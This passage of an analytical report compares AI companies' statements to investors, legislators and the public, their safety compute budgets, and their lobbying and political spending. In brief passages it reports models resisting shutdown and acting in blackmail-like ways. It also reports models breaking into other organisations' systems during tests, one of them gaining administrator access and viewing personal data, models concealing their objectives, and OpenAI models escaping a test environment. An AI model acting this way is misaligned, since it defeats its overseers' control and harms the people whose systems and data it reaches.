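When messages to different audiences differ, contradictions matter more than omissions. A chief executive who gives investors one estimate of a risk and senators another has misled somebody, while one who spends longer on revenue with investors may just be answering their questions. It also matters whether each audience could hear the other message. Anyone can download a prospectus, and its authors know that journalists, regulators and lawyers for future plaintiffs may read it. A document for a few congressional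 offices is closer to a private conversation. Some formats also require or forbid certain content, so a comparison should give more weight to the parts the speaker chose freely.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The risk factors, a standard list of things that could hurt shareholders, fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public as a social network in 2012. SpaceX is a better comparison because it sold shares in 2026 and also trains frontier models. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages.

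The content of Anthropic's disclosures to investors matters more than their length. The company warned of existential risks and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern. It disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and looked at an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It also warned that its ability to measure how well its models' goals match what it intends "may decline", because the models have become better at concealing their objectives.

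Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice.

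*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that Anthropic does not behave sensibly given what its leaders say they believe. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He thinks anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances.

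The main reply to the first two critics is that securities law shapes this kind of text. A company must tell investors about material risks to their investment. Buyers can sue if its registration statement contains a false statement or leaves out an important fact, but the law rarely punishes a company for warning too much. American courts have held that calling a risk hypothetical can mislead investors if the harm has already happened, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the break-ins. Anthropic wrote that even its June notice that it had confidentially filed a draft was published under Rule 135, which limits what a company may announce about a planned share sale.

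This reply largely answers Chakravorti on Anthropic's goals. Every company has to describe risks to investors on the form, so an emphasis on them reveals little about any one company. Chakravorti may still be right that the public needs a different document.

But the law does not explain everything. SpaceX was under the same rules, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has often warned that AI could wipe out humanity, yet Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. The difference may be because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of what its investors are buying. Anthropic's leaders may also have been more willing to put the risk in writing, so the comparison favours Anthropic a little.

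Mowshowitz's point about grammar has some merit. Ortutay quotes Anthropic as warning of existential risks, particularly if AI systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized" or given great autonomy, without saying who would misuse them. But Anthropic was more direct elsewhere, naming its own models and its declining ability to measure them. On the cover page, Anthropic also reminds buyers of its duty to weigh other interests against theirs. A company hiding any willingness to give up profit would have had no reason to say more about it than the law required, although the law did require Anthropic to explain its unusual structure.

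The founders had more freedom in their letter to shareholders, where they wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". That describes people misusing AI better than it describes AI escaping human control, the danger that worries Soares most.

The warnings probably didn't lower Anthropic's share price much. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had previously suggested. The price might have been higher without the warnings, but investors who had read them, or at least the headlines about them, still paid more than Anthropic had first asked. The risk factors are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic thought it couldn't safely leave out than of what it would sacrifice.

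#### Amodei on the danger

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was franker about near-term dangers in essays and interviews than in the filing, which lawyers had checked. Ortutay reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but when Amodei gave the 25% figure at an Axios event in September 2025, he was talking about things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. The warnings that Nolan, Ortutay and Mills quote from the filing use "could" and "may" and give no probability.

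Amodei was less direct about existential risk on television in September than Anthropic was in writing to investors a month later. The journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

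Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment, whose job is to make the company's models' goals match what people intend, reposted Coxon's resignation message. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

Soares is right that this was a poor answer to a direct question, but it is weaker evidence about what Amodei believes. Anthropic had filed its draft prospectus by then, and US law restricts what a company may say publicly while it prepares to sell shares, so its lawyers may have wanted bland interviews. Amodei may also think 10% is not that high. But neither possibility explains the remark about Coxon well. That remark was a factual claim about another person's views, and Amodei could have left it out.

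#### Automating AI research

Messages to different audiences differ most on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a June 2026 post, Anthropic argued that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that safety research and oversight could catch up, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic also planned to bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society to discuss the issue. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it.

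Anthropic did disclose the dangers to investors. It wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that AI could progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Both documents describe the same danger, but the June one presented the decision to the public as a question to settle together, while the October one presented it to investors as something the company had to do to survive.

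Both could be sincere, since a company might want everyone to slow down and still believe that it must race while nobody does. The four months between them also make the comparison looser than the method calls for, because Anthropic may have become more worried about its rivals over the summer. Still, someone who read only the June post would have underestimated how far Anthropic had committed itself. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Soares and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes a similar point. It accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, and of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public.

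#### Slowing down

Anthropic's position on slowing down has been much steadier. Earlier in 2026, when the company loosened its safety rules, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The June post called for the world to have the option to slow down. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Anthropic thus gave journalists, essay readers and investors the same condition, that others slow down too. This consistency is modest evidence that Anthropic means it, since investors would have preferred to hear that the company would never slow down.

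Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft AI safety bill that left out ideas from Amodei's essay on pacing. The draft leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted passed. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it to be asking for what is in the bill.

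Cimino's explanation is plausible for a draft from about the same time as the essay, but it will become less plausible if Anthropic's later drafts also leave out pacing. The draft deserves more weight than another essay would because it was nearly private and Congress can act on it.

### OpenAI before investors, senators and the public

OpenAI's messages to different audiences are easy to compare in the first half of 2023, when Sam Altman spoke to several of them within five months. In January he told a venture capital event in San Francisco that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". OpenAI was also warning investors in its commercial arm to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

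On May 16 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and he proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a 2015 line in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered on that subject. Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

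Altman was blunter with investors and the public than with the senators, the only audience that could pass a law. His statements don't contradict each other, since "significant harm" can include extinction. But senators who heard only the testimony would have come away with a milder view of the risk than his other audiences. Lying to Congress is a federal crime, but the law mostly deters false statements of fact and does little to make witnesses volunteer their fears.

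Altman's proposal for licences was cheap talk at the time, because it would have burdened OpenAI only if Congress had acted on it. On May 24, eight days after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. A company can consistently favour licences for the most powerful models and object to the details of a broader law, but these positions also fit a company that welcomes regulation mostly while it remains hypothetical.

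In May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate again. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". This answer doesn't prove he was insincere, although people often compare it with his 2023 proposal to argue that he was. Cruz had asked about a heavier system than the one Altman had proposed, and in the two years between, OpenAI had gained many more rivals and control of the Senate had changed hands. The comparison does show that the 2023 testimony hadn't bound OpenAI to its position, because Altman faced no obvious consequences for moving away from it.

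OpenAI also gave AGI different meanings for different readers. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newer technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a measurable test, and profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work". The contract is still the better guide to what OpenAI would have done, because Microsoft could have enforced it.

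### Meta on a single day

Mark Zuckerberg addressed two audiences within hours on July 30, 2025, so new information is unlikely to explain differences between the two messages. That morning he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. The letter raised new safety concerns and did not mention advertising. On Meta's quarterly earnings call that afternoon, he repeated the ambition and told investors that an AI system for choosing advertisements had raised conversions, the share of ads that lead to a purchase or other action, by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. When an analyst asked about Meta's plans to release models openly, he brought up the letter's safety concerns without being asked about them.

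Meta's investors therefore heard the ambition, the worry and a commercial reason for the spending that was not in the public letter. Almost any company would leave advertising out of such a letter, whether it mainly wanted to empower people or to sell more ads, so the omission is weak evidence of which goal Meta has. Zuckerberg's safety remark is slightly better evidence, because he had little reason to raise the subject on an investor call.

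## Safety budgets: money, computing power and staff

A developer can list several goals without ranking them, or promise safety to one audience and growth to another, but it has to rank its goals, at least roughly, when it divides up its chips. While safety researchers are using a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs AI models, product and capability researchers have to go without it.

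How a company ranks safety against its other goals is easiest to see in what it does with the next unit of computing power. Suppose a safety team has 5 of a company's 100 units and asks for a sixth. If managers refuse, they think the unit will do more for the company's goals elsewhere. They may care little about safety, or they may think the team has run out of good experiments. An outsider who knows only that the team has 5 units can't tell whether it ever asked for more. A refused request is therefore more informative than the total, especially if the outsider also knows what the team wanted to do.

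For a developer with plenty of cash, computing power is a better guide to priorities than money. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash can hire another safety researcher without giving up an engineer, but it may wait months or years for more chips.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-documented case began on July 5, 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI promised that, during those four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" would go to superintelligence alignment, the work of making such systems do what people intend. Leike wrote that 20% was "not a small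 amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The promise was smaller than it sounded because the words "secured to date" fixed the amount at 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. As a hypothetical example, if capacity doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

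OpenAI also set no schedule for providing the computing power. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. The sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

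In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, Tech Brew reports.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about making future ones safe. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20%.

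In a letter posted on a Senate website, US senators later asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. They requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI said it would keep its promise, according to NDTV, so it did not have to give a number. On August 1, 2024, Altman wrote that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it had not promised all the computing power to one group. But Altman's version also widened what the computing power could be used for. The announcement had distinguished the new effort from OpenAI's existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer, which could count towards the 20% under his wording.

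OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the literal promise, and could probably do so with a small share of its present computing capacity. The refused requests are better evidence of its priorities in 2023 and 2024, because granting them would have taken chips from other uses. Kahn's sources were close to the team, so they may have been inclined to think its budget was too small. But several of them feared losing their jobs or shares by speaking, and OpenAI could have rebutted them with a single figure.

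It is less clear whose priorities the refusals reflect. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned, and that nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it computing power. On their account, the allocation depended partly on Sutskever's standing in the company. Another source said the shortage existed from the start. If so, the quarrel can't fully explain the shortage, and managers probably preferred other uses of the chips even before then.

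### OpenAI's spending on monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. The system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run trained models) that it monitors. OpenAI released this figure after its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

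*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. It is measured relative to the computing power used for the monitored work, so if that work took up a quarter of a company's computing power, the overhead would be 5% of the total.

OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes this as a shift of resources towards safety. That is partly right, since OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new secure systems, but it did not say how much computing power that work gained.

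The expense is more telling because OpenAI's losses were growing. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss rose from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, on revenue of $6.7 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were unhappy with the gap. This pressure gave OpenAI a reason to economise on monitoring, but another break-in could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. The spending is therefore consistent with concern for both safety and the business.

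### Totals without a safety line

The largest public figures are for computing power that developers have agreed to buy. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. This total is his own, and how long Anthropic has to pay matters as much as the sum. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI that it had committed to roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud services. That would average $175 billion a year, more than six times OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate.

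Announced commitments can shrink before anyone pays them. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's data centre deal with the chipmaker Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than previously reported. The totals also don't isolate spending on capability, because companies use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train new models and run safety experiments. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI OpenAI compute spend* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development and $2 billion on inference in 2024.

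None of these figures shows safety spending separately, and no frontier developer appears to publish such a figure. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense, but not to break it down by purpose. Google's and Meta's totals also include a great deal of work outside AI.

Staff numbers are scarcer still. OpenAI's superalignment team had about 25 people in May 2024, but that figure is far out of date and excludes the company's other safety staff. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI around that time, including co-founder John Schulman. Departures show that a company has lost experience, but outsiders cannot tell whether its safety effort shrank without knowing how many people it hired. Job titles also do not reliably show what people work on, since OpenAI could move the superalignment researchers to other teams and leave their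 daily work much the same or change it completely.

### Counting papers instead

Researchers without access to safety budgets can count publications instead. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. To avoid counting joint work twice, they credited each institution according to its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

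Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with the high-risk areas that Strauss and colleagues searched for, such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. Six corporate papers covered behavioural risks such as flattering users, and none covered addiction.

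Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. These causes reflect different goals. A company that avoids studying how its product harms users may be protecting its sales, while one that studies alignment because it fears extinction is working on the danger it considers worst. The 4% figure supports the claim that companies neglect harms to current users, but it doesn't show that they neglect safety in general.

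The 16% is also a poor proxy for safety's share of a budget, because one paper may need a researcher and a laptop while another needs thousands of chips. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish safety work and keep capability work secret, and the study found signs that publishing fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. If a company wrote 16 safety papers and 84 others, then stopped publishing half of the others, the safety share of its published papers would rise from 16% to 28% with no change in its research.

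### One activity, two purposes

Even with full access to the accounts, an analyst would have to decide what counts as safety spending, because much safety work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI listed this technique among its alignment methods in 2023, but it also makes chatbots follow instructions, which is a large part of why people pay for them. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

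Suppose a developer divides 100 units of computing power as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Work | Units | Narrow count of safety | Broad count of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research for future models and tests for dangerous abilities | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Training models to be helpful and harmless | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Other research, training and products | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety share | 100 | 5% | 30% |

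Both counts are defensible, so the company could truthfully report 30% and a critic 5%. The choice of count can also change which of two companies ranks higher. A rival that spent 8 units on the first row and 10 on the second would rank above this company on the narrow count (8% to 5%) but below it on the broad count (18% to 30%).

Comparing a company's safety budget with what it would have spent if it cared nothing for safety helps show its goals. Such a company would still train its models to be helpful and mostly harmless, because customers dislike a chatbot that ignores or insults them. If it would have spent 22 of the 25 units anyway, and 1 of the first 5 to satisfy large customers, concern for safety explains only 7 of the 30. Outsiders can't observe this figure, but they can look for spending that does little for the product or slows it down.

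The two purposes are hardest to separate in the automation of research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives this lower priority because of the urgency of recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that these two look like very similar technologies and that OpenAI is hardly steering away from self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Pachocki's statement is good evidence that OpenAI ranks the pair above mathematics, but not of how it ranks alignment against self-improvement, since the same investment serves both. OpenAI would have to choose between them once the automated researcher was ready and had limited chips to work with.

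### Whether safety needs the money

Defenders of small safety budgets can reply that good ideas and good researchers are scarcer than chips. A theorist may need no GPUs, and 25 people can design only a limited number of experiments. Safety's share of a fast-growing budget can also fall without any cut in spending. A company that spent 20% of a $5 billion research budget on safety and later 2% of a $50 billion one would have spent $1 billion each time.

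Some kinds of safety work are probably held back more by a shortage of ideas than by a shortage of resources. That explanation fits OpenAI's superalignment team badly, because a team short of ideas would not have kept asking for computing power. OpenAI's plan in 2023 was to build an automated alignment researcher and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Monitoring is also expensive, because its cost grows with the amount of activity that a company monitors. A developer that ran ten times as many models would need about ten times as much monitoring at the August 2026 rate, however clever its researchers were.

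Automation also weakens the argument that staff, rather than computing power, limit safety research. If AI systems can do more of the research, developers can expand it by adding chips. By September 2026 OpenAI had, by its own measurements, a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results, so good judgement may remain scarce for some time. But a company that relies on automated alignment research can't easily argue that alignment needs little computing power.

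If a shortage of staff were really limiting a company's safety work, its records would show that its safety teams left part of their computing budget unused and that it couldn't fill vacancies even at high salaries.

### Figures that would settle it

A developer could answer most of these questions by publishing a few numbers each year. It would report how much computing power actually went to safety work, defined both narrowly and broadly, and keep the definitions fixed so that it couldn't raise safety's share by relabelling projects. It would adjust chip hours for the age of the chips, because an hour on an older chip supports less research. For staff, it would report full-time equivalents and unfilled posts.

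It would also report how many requests for extra capacity each kind of team made and how many it granted. If managers refused 80% of the safety teams' requests and 30% of the product teams', a general shortage of chips could not explain the difference, although weaker proposals from the safety teams might. An outside auditor could check the figures against the computing clusters' job logs and read a sample of the refused proposals.

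OpenAI's four-year pledge of computing power for superintelligence alignment ends in July 2027, which would be an obvious time to publish figures on it. To show that it kept the pledge, OpenAI would need to disclose how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how much it then gave to superintelligence alignment each year, and which projects it counted.

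## Lobbying and political spending

Lobbying is often better evidence of what a company wants than its speeches are. Much of it happens in letters and meetings that the company doesn't expect the public to see, and it deals with particular clauses. A request to delete a clause that lets a state sue before a disaster happens shows more about what the company wants than "We support sensible regulation," which is compatible with almost any law.

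The amount developers spend on lobbying is less informative about their goals. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying from January to March 2026. That averages less than $2 million per company, which a frontier developer can afford whatever its goals.

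Companies also influence policy in ways other than amendments. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and companies' control of information in nine.

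Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, that is, bent it to serve private interests over public ones. They worried most about weak regulation or none at all. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly by convenience, so the counts reflect what informed outsiders had noticed and don't measure how much each channel changed the law. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important. The interviews took place 18 months before the first big AI political fund launched, so that number would probably be higher today.

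### Four contests over AI laws

| Law | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class | Little public record of its requests | Put the duties on companies that deploy models | A wide exemption for open models |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Opposed; leave the issue to Congress | Asked for penalties after harm, not before; then gave lukewarm support | Opposed | Opposed; feared liability for other people's use of open models |
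| California SB 53 (2025) | Count EU or federal commitments as compliance | Endorsed | Trade groups opposed it | Trade groups opposed it; Meta called the signed law a positive step |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the amended law | Worried about its breadth, then welcomed the amended law | No prominent request of its own | An alliance it co-founded called the bill unworkable |

Google and Meta often lobby through trade associations, which makes their own requests harder to trace. Some experts told Wei and colleagues that large companies may have more control than small ones over an association's decisions, and that the association's positions can give policymakers the impression of an industry consensus.

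**The EU AI Act.** The European Commission's 2021 proposal applied its main duties to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide how to treat models that people can use for almost anything. In a 2022 paper that TIME later obtained, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not a high-risk system by itself. Google argued that deployers know how they will use a model and its developer often doesn't. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it would also have moved most of the duties from Google to its customers.

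The companies got part of what they wanted. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, but it gives their developers separate duties, which are stricter for the most capable models. Open models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks.

In July 2025 the developers had to decide whether to sign a voluntary code of practice for complying with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal fits its earlier lobbying and shows that the other three could also have refused.

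California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Early versions would have let the state's attorney general sue over poor precautions before any catastrophe had happened.

Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to limit this power and to drop a planned state agency. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so detailed rules might lock in bad ones, whereas liability after a disaster would give companies a reason to find good ones. Wiener accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

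OpenAI argued in its letter of opposition that Congress should regulate AI and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. OpenAI's objection would apply equally to good and bad state laws, so it reveals little about which safety duties the company would accept. Its March 2025 federal proposal is more informative. OpenAI proposed that the White House shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. If the company had objected only to a patchwork of state rules, it could have asked for binding federal rules instead.

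Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied to models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their use was.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second and lighter bill. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

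SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A public investigation that exposes internal records is probably a bigger deterrent.

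Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it passed. The company argued that the bill would make public the practices that leading developers already followed and stop them from quietly dropping those practices to compete. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. This would have avoided duplicate work, but it could also have weakened California requirements that the other arrangements lacked, depending on how the state wrote the exemption.

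New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position but worried the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. The AI Alliance, which Meta founded with IBM, campaigned against it.

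Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and asked for a federal law. Their praise came after the outcome was settled, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's early endorsement of SB 53.

### Money for candidates

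Assemblymember Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and became the main target of the AI industry's election spending. Most of that money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Network | Main backers | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
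| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm); Amodei ($1 million) | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's own committees | Meta ($65 million, of which it got $25 million back) | State politicians who favour the AI industry |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and less transparent groups by September. The center argues that the industry's earlier donations to President Trump clearly led to policies that benefited it. The timing doesn't always support this. For example, Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund in December 2024, but Republicans had already promised that July to repeal President Biden's AI order.

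*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures for that race: more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future thus defeated an opponent without electing an ally, and Public First lost despite spending almost twice as much.

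The race is still good evidence of the donors' priorities. Leading the Future chose to make an example of the author of a particular law when it could have spent the money on candidates who agreed with it. The race is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities, since Brockman gave his own money and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The company said the group could not use the July donation to influence any election, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). This restriction matters less than it seems to, because money for lobbying and issue advertisements can free other donors' money for candidates. Anthropic was funding the promotion of rules that would bind both it and its rivals, which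 is better evidence of concern than a speech. It was also funding opposition to another network, whose backers had invested in its rival OpenAI.

Meta spent its money at the state level. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta received the $25 million refund shortly before the election. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests gave at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups in legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

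AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, with poor results. The most they spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, and that Democrats won control of Congress. Stan puts Leading the Future's remaining funds at just over $20 million.

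*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent on competitive races went to losers. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, so the finding is more about crypto than AI. But White also describes how crypto donors reward loyalty by giving to candidates who are going to win anyway, a tactic AI donors seem to have copied. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on safe seats makes sense for donors who want access to members of Congress whichever party controls it.

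### The federal bill that leaked

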